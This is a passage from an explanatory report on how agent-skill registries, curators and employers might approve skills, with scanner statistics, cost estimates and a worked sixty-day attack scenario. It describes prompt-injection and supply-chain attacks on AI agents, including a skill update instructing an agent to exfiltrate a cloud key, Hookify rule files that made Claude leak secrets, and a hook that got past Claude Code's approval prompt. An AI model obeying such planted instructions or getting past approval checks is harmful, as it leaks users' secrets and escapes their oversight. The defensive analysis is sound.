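| Cisco, with a language model | Yang and colleagues | 95.1% | 17.8% | 17,900 | 0.8% | 42% |
| Sentry, with a language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% | 23,500 | 0.7% | 36% |

A scanner whose alarms are mostly false can still save reviewers a great deal of work. In the worked example, people would have to read 5,136 skills instead of 100,000, which would cut the reviewing time from 28 person-years to less than one and a half. They would find one malicious skill for every 35 harmless ones. About one in 5,900 of the skills that passed the scan would still be malicious, compared with one in 625 before it. The scanner would be a poor choice for blocking skills automatically, because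 it would block nearly 5,000 harmless skills to stop 144 malicious ones.

A scanner's false-alarm rate in a test may not hold in a registry. At its benchmark rate of 5 percent, MalSkills would have raised about 7,500 false alarms among the 150,108 skills, but the researchers found only 220. As a result, 65 percent of its alarms were correct, far more than the formula predicts from the benchmark. A possible reason is that the harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones, which may use more commands and outside services than the average listing.

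On ClawHub, NVIDIA's SkillSpector warns against installing 45.8 percent of the roughly 84,500 skills for which Yang and colleagues obtained its results. Having people spend half an hour checking each of those 38,700 warnings would take almost half as much work as having them read the whole registry. ClawHub instead uses ClawScan's language model to assess the warnings, which avoids that work but leaves the final judgment to another scanner.

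### Who would pay, and who would be liable

Reading all of ClawHub once would cost about $3.5 million, assuming each reviewer costs $150,000 a year. A large company could afford that, but a volunteer project probably could not. Package registries already struggle to pay for less than that. According to *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), they depend on donated infrastructure, small paid teams and unpaid volunteers. The foundation wants companies that rely on registries to become paying customers because donations do not grow with demand. It is speaking for the registries, but npm's and PyPI's reluctance to review packages by hand supports its account.

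Volunteers have kept Debian going for decades, largely because they use the programs they package. Some groups of skill users, such as scientists in one field, might maintain the skills they share for the same reason. A general registry would probably have more trouble finding volunteers to review its marketing and cryptocurrency skills.

Agent makers have more money and a direct interest in catching malicious skills, which act through their products. But they also benefit from a large choice of skills, which gives them a reason to approve quickly. Their own collections are small enough to review thoroughly. *@skills* (2026) counted 379 skills in Anthropic's official plugin collections, which would take about 190 hours to read.

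Companies can also look after the skills for their own products. *@skills* lists 138 from AWS, 92 from Google and 70 from the search company Elastic. These three and seven other companies on the list have 557 skills in total, which one person could review in about two months. The companies know their products and already answer to customers for them. But a company has no reason to review a stranger's skill that is unrelated to its products, such as a database company reviewing a skill for expense claims.

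Employers pay for review when they check skills for their staff. A company that uses 50 skills could review them in 25 hours. If 1,000 companies did this separately, they would spend 25,000 hours, nearly enough to have read everything on ClawHub in April. A commercial catalogue can spread the cost of a review among its customers.

ClawHub publishes skills under MIT-0, a licence that provides them "as is" and disclaims liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption would probably cover a volunteer reviewer but not a company selling approved skills. The directive compensates private individuals, so an employer harmed by a bad skill would rely mainly on its contract with the vendor.

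Approving a skill can therefore expose a company to legal claims that listing it would not. This risk gives a commercial reviewer a reason to check carefully, but also to approve few skills and define narrowly what its approval means.

### Going round a small catalogue

If a catalogue lacks a skill or takes weeks to approve it, users can install it from GitHub with one command. Arch users similarly turn to the AUR when the official repositories lack a program. People who get used to installing skills from GitHub may stop checking the catalogue, even for skills it has.

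A small catalogue may cover most installations because downloads are concentrated, but most of its users might still occasionally need a skill from outside it. *Agent Skills* (2026), a study of published Claude skills, found that web-search skills averaged 1,268 downloads although they made up only 1.4 percent of listings. Suppose a catalogue has 95 percent of the skills people want, and each person wants 20. If their choices are independent, about 64 percent of them will want at least one skill that the catalogue lacks. At 99 percent coverage, the share falls to 18 percent.

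Even so, the catalogue would reduce the number of unreviewed skills from 20 per person to about one. A missing skill also matters less than a missing package, because an agent can often do the task without the skill, while a program usually cannot run without a library it depends on. Chen, Xia and colleagues tested eight models and found that skills lowered the score on 15 percent of tasks and made no difference on another 17 percent. Users can also write a short skill themselves, or have an agent draft one, instead of installing a stranger's.

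Delay is a bigger problem than the total amount of review work. If 200 people at a company each wanted one skill from outside the catalogue, reviewing all the requests would take at most 100 hours. But somebody who needs a skill today will not wait two weeks for a review, so reviewers have to answer each request before the person gives up and installs the skill directly.

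## Where should approval sit under each model?

Someone could approve a skill at five points on its way to an agent: when the registry receives a version, when a curator admits it to a collection, when a waiting period ends, when an employer adds it to its own catalogue, and when a user installs it. The people at each point have different information.

| Point | Who decides | What they can see | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
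|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, at publication | Registry staff, mostly through scanners | Every upload and each account's history | Known malware, mass uploads | Minutes per version, plus staff to check alarms | Harmful instructions look ordinary, or arrive later from a website |
| Curator, at inclusion | A reviewer who selects skills | The folder and its stated purpose | Lookalike names, access the skill doesn't need | Skilled reading of each version | She misses something, or stops reading updates |
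| Timed promotion | A rule that somebody has set | Reports from earlier users | Attacks that somebody exposes quickly | Late fixes | Nobody reports a problem in time |
| Employer's catalogue | The employer's reviewers | The folder, and the data and keys its agents can reach | Access that is wrong for this employer | Repeats work done elsewhere; staff have to wait | Staff install from somewhere else |
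| Installation | The user | The task, the description and whatever she reads | Unnecessary skills, crude attacks | A few minutes for every user and update | She accepts without reading, or an agent installs without her |

Reviewers at the start of this sequence save work for everyone after them, but they know the least about where the skill will run. Unlike the employer, ClawHub's staff can't tell whether receipt-table, the invented expense skill, will run on a laptop with nothing valuable on it or on a server that holds the key to a company's cloud account.

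However, only the registry sees everything a publisher uploads. Red Hat's *Every layer counts* (2026) mentions a VirusTotal scan that found 314 malicious skills from a single publisher on OpenClaw's marketplace. The registry can remove all of them by closing one account, while users would have to recognise them one at a time.

A waiting period does not itself include a review. If a skill has few users and scanners can't interpret its instructions, a week may pass without anyone learning anything new about it.

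### What each model asks of users

Someone who installs Debian chooses a source once. After that, packages and updates reach her through people and rules she has already accepted, unless she adds an outside repository. With an open registry, she has to choose again for every package and every update she doesn't let through automatically.

Suppose a company has 200 employees who each use 20 skills, and each skill changes four times a year. With an open registry, employees would make 20,000 decisions in the first year, covering 4,000 installations and 16,000 updates. At five minutes each, these would take almost 1,700 hours. If the employees use 300 different skills between them, a curator would make 1,500 decisions, which would take 750 hours even at half an hour each.

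Few employees would make their share of the 20,000 decisions. Most would let updates install automatically, which amounts to approving in advance whatever the publisher releases.

If an agent searches a registry and installs what it finds, it may do so without any person's approval. The publisher then strongly influences which skill is installed, because models rely heavily on a skill's description. A company can make the decision in advance by restricting the sources. In Claude Code, administrators can use the strictKnownMarketplaces setting to limit the plugin marketplaces that staff may add. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial* describes another setting that blocks particular marketplaces. A list of permitted sources is safer than a list of blocked ones, because anyone can start a new marketplace with a file in a git repository. Both settings apply to marketplaces, so a company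 would need another control for skills that arrive inside a copied project.

Agents can also write skills for themselves. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) treats this as a separate threat, since an agent that makes an error or reads hostile text could write a harmful skill, register it and start using it. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill collections that change over time, argues that a system that creates and combines skills automatically must also audit those operations automatically. Debian and npm offer little guidance here because both start with a person or build system uploading a package.

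### What an approval should attach to, and when it should lapse

| Attached to | What stays approved | When it should lapse | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Any folder with that name | The name changes hands or returns after deletion | Any bad update |
| Publisher | Everything the account releases | A new maintainer or owner, or a report of stolen credentials | A theft that nobody has noticed |
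| Exact bytes | One version of the folder | Any file changes | Packages and web pages outside the folder |
| Requested permissions | Any version that asks for no more | A request for a new key, tool or website | Harm within the existing permissions |

Approving exact bytes is the safest way to decide what may run, but on its own it means a new review for every spelling fix. Permissions can help a reviewer decide how much attention a new version needs. A quick look at the changes may be enough if version 1.1 of receipt-table only rewords a step, but somebody should read the whole skill if the new version requires a cloud key.

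This works only if the permissions are narrow. Receipt-table's metadata already allows any command that begins with "python", so a thief could use Python to read the cloud key without changing the list of permissions. The request could also be an ordinary sentence in SKILL.md, which a comparison of metadata wouldn't detect.

Approval of a publisher should lapse when control changes hands, as it did with event-stream when its owner made a stranger a maintainer. But a stolen account keeps its old name and history, so this rule would miss the theft until the real owner noticed. Tanaka and colleagues cite research that found early signs of risk in npm packages, including maintainers whose email domains had expired. An attacker can register such a domain, receive the maintainer's email and reset the password.

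OpenAI's Codex ties the approval of a hook to its exact bytes. A hook is a command that the agent's software runs automatically at a set moment. The user must review each hook, and OpenAI says that Codex records the hook's hash and skips a changed hook until the user trusts it again. Datadog Security Labs points out that the review covers the hook's definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. If the definition says "run check.py", someone can rewrite check.py without changing the hash. A hash of the whole skill folder avoids this particular gap.

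Approving a skill's folder by its hash doesn't cover files stored elsewhere. In June 2026 the security company AIR built a harmless-looking skill, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that it got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR then changed the content behind a link in the skill, and the folder's hash would still have matched the approved one. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but the company sells security products and that figure is its own. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found independent traces of the operation on GitHub, including the pull request (a proposed change to a repository) and its review.

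A reviewer could reject any skill that loads instructions from a website, but that would exclude some useful ones, such as those that look up current documentation.

Some approvals apply to a folder rather than to the specific files in it. Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, reads rule files in the user's project folder. Pluto Security found that it passed the text of these files to the model as trusted instructions. The researchers wrote five malicious rules that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak passwords or other secrets. According to Red Hat, Anthropic closed the report on the grounds that the software worked as designed, since the user had trusted the folder and therefore the instructions in it. By that reasoning, the approval also covers any file that someone adds to the folder later.

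An approval may need to lapse even when the skill has not changed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a lockfile that records each skill's version, hash and trust score at the time of approval. If the same version later gets a lower score, perhaps because somebody has found a weakness, the user knows to review the skill again. A hash alone would show only that the file was the same.

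### One skill over sixty days

Suppose a company reads version 1.0 of the skill receipt-table and approves it on day 0. On day 30 an attacker takes over the account of Alice, the skill's publisher, and releases version 1.1. The new instructions tell the agent to read the company's cloud key "to choose the right server" and send it to a website. The company's agents use the skill daily on computers that hold the key.

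The company could handle updates in four ways:

- Its software installs each update at once.
- Its software installs each update after a seven-day hold.
- A curator pins the skill to one commit and reviews new versions three days after release, so she looks at 1.1 on day 33.
- Each user pins a hash and looks at updates from time to time, in this case on day 44.

In the first case, somebody discovers the attack on day 32, and in the second, on day 60. In both, the registry withdraws 1.1 and the company deletes its copies that same day. In the third, Alice herself releases 1.1 on day 30 to fix a flaw in extract.py, and attackers start exploiting the old version on day 31. The table shows how many days the company is exposed in each case.

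| Arrangement | Attack found on day 32 | Attack found on day 60 | Genuine fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates | 2 days | 30 days | None |
| Seven-day hold | None | 23 days | 6 days |
| Curator pins a commit | None | None if she rejects 1.1, otherwise 27 days | 2 days |
| User pins a hash | None | None if she rejects 1.1, otherwise 16 days | 13 days |

When somebody finds the attack on day 32, the delay alone protects the company. The registry withdraws the version before the curator or the users have looked at it, so it doesn't matter whether they would have noticed the theft.

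If discovery comes on day 60, the hold is almost useless, because it only reduces the exposure from 30 days to 23 and the thief needs just one run to get the key. Stopping the theft then depends on whether the curator or the user reads the new version and asks why an expense skill needs a cloud key. Red Hat gives a similar example of a skill that checks a project's settings but also asks for the user's Amazon cloud passwords. The request comes with a plausible reason, and every other line is harmless. Code scanners would find nothing to examine, but a person who compares the request with the skill's purpose might object.

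A hash protects only users who approved the skill before day 30. Someone who first installs it on day 40 and pins what she receives has pinned the thief's version, and later checks will confirm that she still has it. The curator's commit protects new users too, as long as the curator hasn't accepted 1.1.

The genuine fix reverses much of the order. Automatic updates, the worst choice against the thief, are the best one here, and the careful user who rarely accepts changes stays exposed longest. Which matters more depends on how often each event happens. Let m be the chance that a new release is malicious and that somebody exposes it within a week, and let M be the resulting loss. Let f be the chance that a release repairs a flaw which attackers would use against this company within the same week, and let F be the loss in that case. A seven-day hold is worthwhile if

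mM > fF.

For example, suppose the two losses are equal and one release in 1,000 is malicious and exposed within a week, so m is 0.001. If one release in 100 is an urgent fix, and attackers would reach the company within the week in 7 percent of those cases, then f is 0.0007 and the hold is slightly better. If two releases in 100 were urgent fixes, f would be 0.0014 and the hold would do more harm than good. These figures are invented, and good measurements for skills don't seem to exist. But if a trusted person can read an urgent fix and let it through early, f becomes much smaller and the hold is easier to justify.

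The example also assumes that the skill was harmless on day 0. The security company OX Security examined more than 542,000 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* appears to report that 82 percent of the malicious tool servers (services that agents call over a network) OX Security found were malicious in the first version it saw. If skills follow the same pattern, the first approval has to provide most of the protection, because pinning would only preserve the malicious version.

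### Who should approve?

Upstream curation allows one careful review to serve everyone who uses a skill, and the curator can fix any problems she finds. According to Techzine's *Chainguard introduces a secure catalog for agent skills*, Chainguard fixes weaknesses in a skill before developers get it and checks the skill again after every update. Red Hat publishes skills that contain its own engineers' practices, so the company that best understands the task is also responsible for the instructions.

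But a curator's mistakes reach everybody, as happened when Debian accepted the XZ backdoor into testing. Attackers also have a reason to deceive or bribe curators. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called SIGIL, in which reviewers put down a deposit before they vote on a skill. They can lose money if they vote against the consensus or if later evidence overturns their vote. In tests on 1,079 skills, the reviewing committee missed 1.5 percent of the malicious ones, and its accuracy stayed stable when 20 to 40 percent of the reviewers colluded. However, the penalty for disagreeing with the consensus could discourage a reviewer who has noticed a problem that the others missed. The design also assumes that honest reviewers control most of the vote.

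An argument for having the registry delay new versions is that a delay on the server also protects users who never change a setting. One reader of Brockmeier's article rejected the charge that it is unfair to wait while others run the risk, arguing that users of any stable Linux release do the same and nobody objects.

A delay does little against malware that lasts for months, and such malware has already appeared in skills. In the TrojanPony campaign, attackers copy well-known skills, add words such as "improved", and keep most of the expected behaviour while installing a password stealer on Windows. AIR dates the campaign to July 2026 and had counted 487 public repositories containing the malware by 26 November, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. A week's delay would probably have made little difference to most of those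 copies. Delays also hold up urgent fixes, and another LWN reader pointed out that most users can't tell which updates are urgent. Indexes such as skills.sh couldn't enforce a delay because the files stay on GitHub.

An employer that keeps an internal catalogue can consider which data and keys its agents could reach, which a registry cannot do. It also bears the loss if its approval decision is wrong. *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends a git repository in which each skill has named owners, every change goes through a pull request with a short security checklist, and the inventory records the hash of each installed skill. Trent estimates that most teams get 80 percent of the benefit this way without new infrastructure.

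Red Hat's guidance supports parts of this arrangement, although it doesn't recommend a catalogue. Its August 2026 article for publishers of Claude Code plugins says that a second person should review every change, with no exceptions for senior staff, and that two people should review changes to sensitive files. This prevents someone with one stolen account from releasing anything alone. For organisations that publish plugins across many teams, Red Hat suggests central rules that allow only signed packages with provenance. An earlier article, *Agent Skills*, advises companies to consider reviewing the code of every new version of a skill they plan to use.

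Staff may not use an internal catalogue. SecureFlag's *Inside the OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) says that developers often install skills without approval, tracking or review, and cites research that only 34 percent of enterprises have AI-specific security controls. Restricting which marketplaces are permitted helps, but reviewers still have to answer requests quickly. A company of five people may also have nobody competent to review skills.

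purplesyringa argues that the decision should be left to the user installing the package, since nobody owes users a review. She lists tools that make it practical for users to review Rust packages themselves. Users can pin versions, read the submitted source on the registry's website, and list available updates without installing them. She thinks a quick check catches most simple attacks.

This argument is in some ways stronger for skills, since most consist of a few pages of prose. Red Hat offers users a five-minute check of a plugin's repository: do other people review changes, do releases have tags, is there a contact for security reports? Users should then read the skill files for four things:

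- access to files or passwords outside the skill's purpose;
- ways for data to leave the computer;
- commands such as "always" or "regardless of", or requests not to tell the user something;
- examples and setup sections that a reader is likely to skim.

Red Hat calls this reading signals rather than verification, because a determined attacker could build a repository that passes.

Even if nobody owes users a review, someone other than the user might catch more attacks with less work. Volunteers who run a registry may reasonably refuse to do reviews, but an agent maker that runs a marketplace for its own paying customers has a weaker case for refusing. And when an agent installs skills on its own, no user is there to take the care that purplesyringa wants at installation.

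Others expect approval to fail and want to limit what an approved skill can do. If the agent in the example has no access to the cloud key, the thief can't steal it, whether somebody finds the attack on day 32 or day 60. The same limit works when a website changes after review or a receipt contains hidden instructions. Red Hat recommends that an agent never have more permissions than its user, and ideally only those the task requires. It also advises running the agent in an isolated environment with restricted internet access.

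These limits are hard to set well. Many skills need powerful access to be useful, and a skill that may read expense claims and send email can leak the claims by email without exceeding its permissions. A malicious plugin can also attack the controls. Red Hat cites a PromptArmor demonstration in which a hook got past Claude Code's request for user approval. Red Hat also describes the allowed-tools line in a skill's metadata as a way to limit an agent's tools. But the line exempts the tools it lists from the usual approval prompts, so a company that adds it as a safeguard could remove those prompts by mistake.

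Asking a person to confirm every risky action doesn't solve the problem either. Metere argues that people who receive many such requests soon approve them all without reading. He proposes that the number of requests should depend on how thoroughly somebody has checked the skill:

| Level | What somebody has done | When the agent's software asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Before every action it can't undo, such as sending an email |
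| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouched for its list of permissions | Before such an action outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests that try to make it misbehave | As for "declared", but the software stops the session if its records don't match what happened |
| Formal | A program has proved that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

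A change to the skill requires a new check before the next session. Metere admits that the "formal" level is only an aspiration and sketches a way of testing the system, so the paper argues for a design more than it shows that the design works. Still, it explains why permission limits don't replace approval. Without an earlier review, the software has to ask about everything, and people stop reading the questions.

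### Combining the approval points

Shen and colleagues classified 11 of 12 earlier defences for skills and similar tools as working at only one stage. Five examine a skill before admission, and six control the agent while it uses the skill. SIGIL connects the two stages. Its registry stores the approved contents or their hash, the permissions, the reviewers' report and the version history. Each time an agent loads a skill, a separate program compares the files with that record and enforces the permissions. In the researchers' tests, the program detected every altered local copy, and querying the registry took between 52 and 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of database. Comparing the files with the record can't detect a malicious skill that the reviewers approved.

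A company can get a similar effect by combining simpler controls. The table applies four combinations to the receipt-table example. "Limited access" means the agent can't reach the cloud key and can contact only websites on a list.

| Combination | Attack found on day 32 | Attack found on day 60 | Genuine fix | Linked page changes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry scan and automatic updates | Key stolen if the scan misses it | Key stolen if the scan misses it | Arrives at once | Key at risk |
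| Registry scan, seven-day hold and limited access | Never installed | Installed, but can't reach the key | Six days late | Key out of reach |
| Outside curator with pinned commits, and no other source allowed | Never installed | Depends on the curator | Depends on the curator | Key at risk |
| Internal catalogue with pinned commits, a test group and limited access | Probably never installed | Depends on the reviewers, but can't reach the key | The company can release it early | Key out of reach |

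Another control helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. If three scanners each missed one malicious skill in five, and their misses were unrelated, all three would miss only about one in 125. But scanners often look for the same signs. One skill infected by TrojanPony was still in a public directory after three automated services had each passed it. Adding a fourth scanner might achieve less than taking the cloud key away from the agent, which protects the key even if every scanner misses a malicious skill.

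The second combination suits a person working alone, because it requires no reviewing after setup. Its weakness is that fixes arrive late, though she can let an urgent version through early after reading the changes. She also needs an installer that supports a hold, which many skill installers don't.

A larger company can run a small version of Debian's system. MPT Solutions' *Your Claude Plugin Marketplace Needs More Than a Git Repo* suggests two internal marketplaces, a stable one and a "canary" one for developers who volunteer to try new versions early. Each pins its plugins to exact commits, and the company promotes a version by moving its commit from canary to stable. The testers have agreed to take the risk, unlike people who happen to install a new npm release first. They should still work without access to important keys, since they are the first to run anything the reviewers missed.

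Both the curator and the company need a fast route for urgent fixes, and, as in Debian, the publisher shouldn't be able to open it alone. A company could require two of its own reviewers to read an urgent version before they shorten the hold. The publisher could start this review by claiming that an update is urgent, but the claim alone wouldn't shorten the hold.
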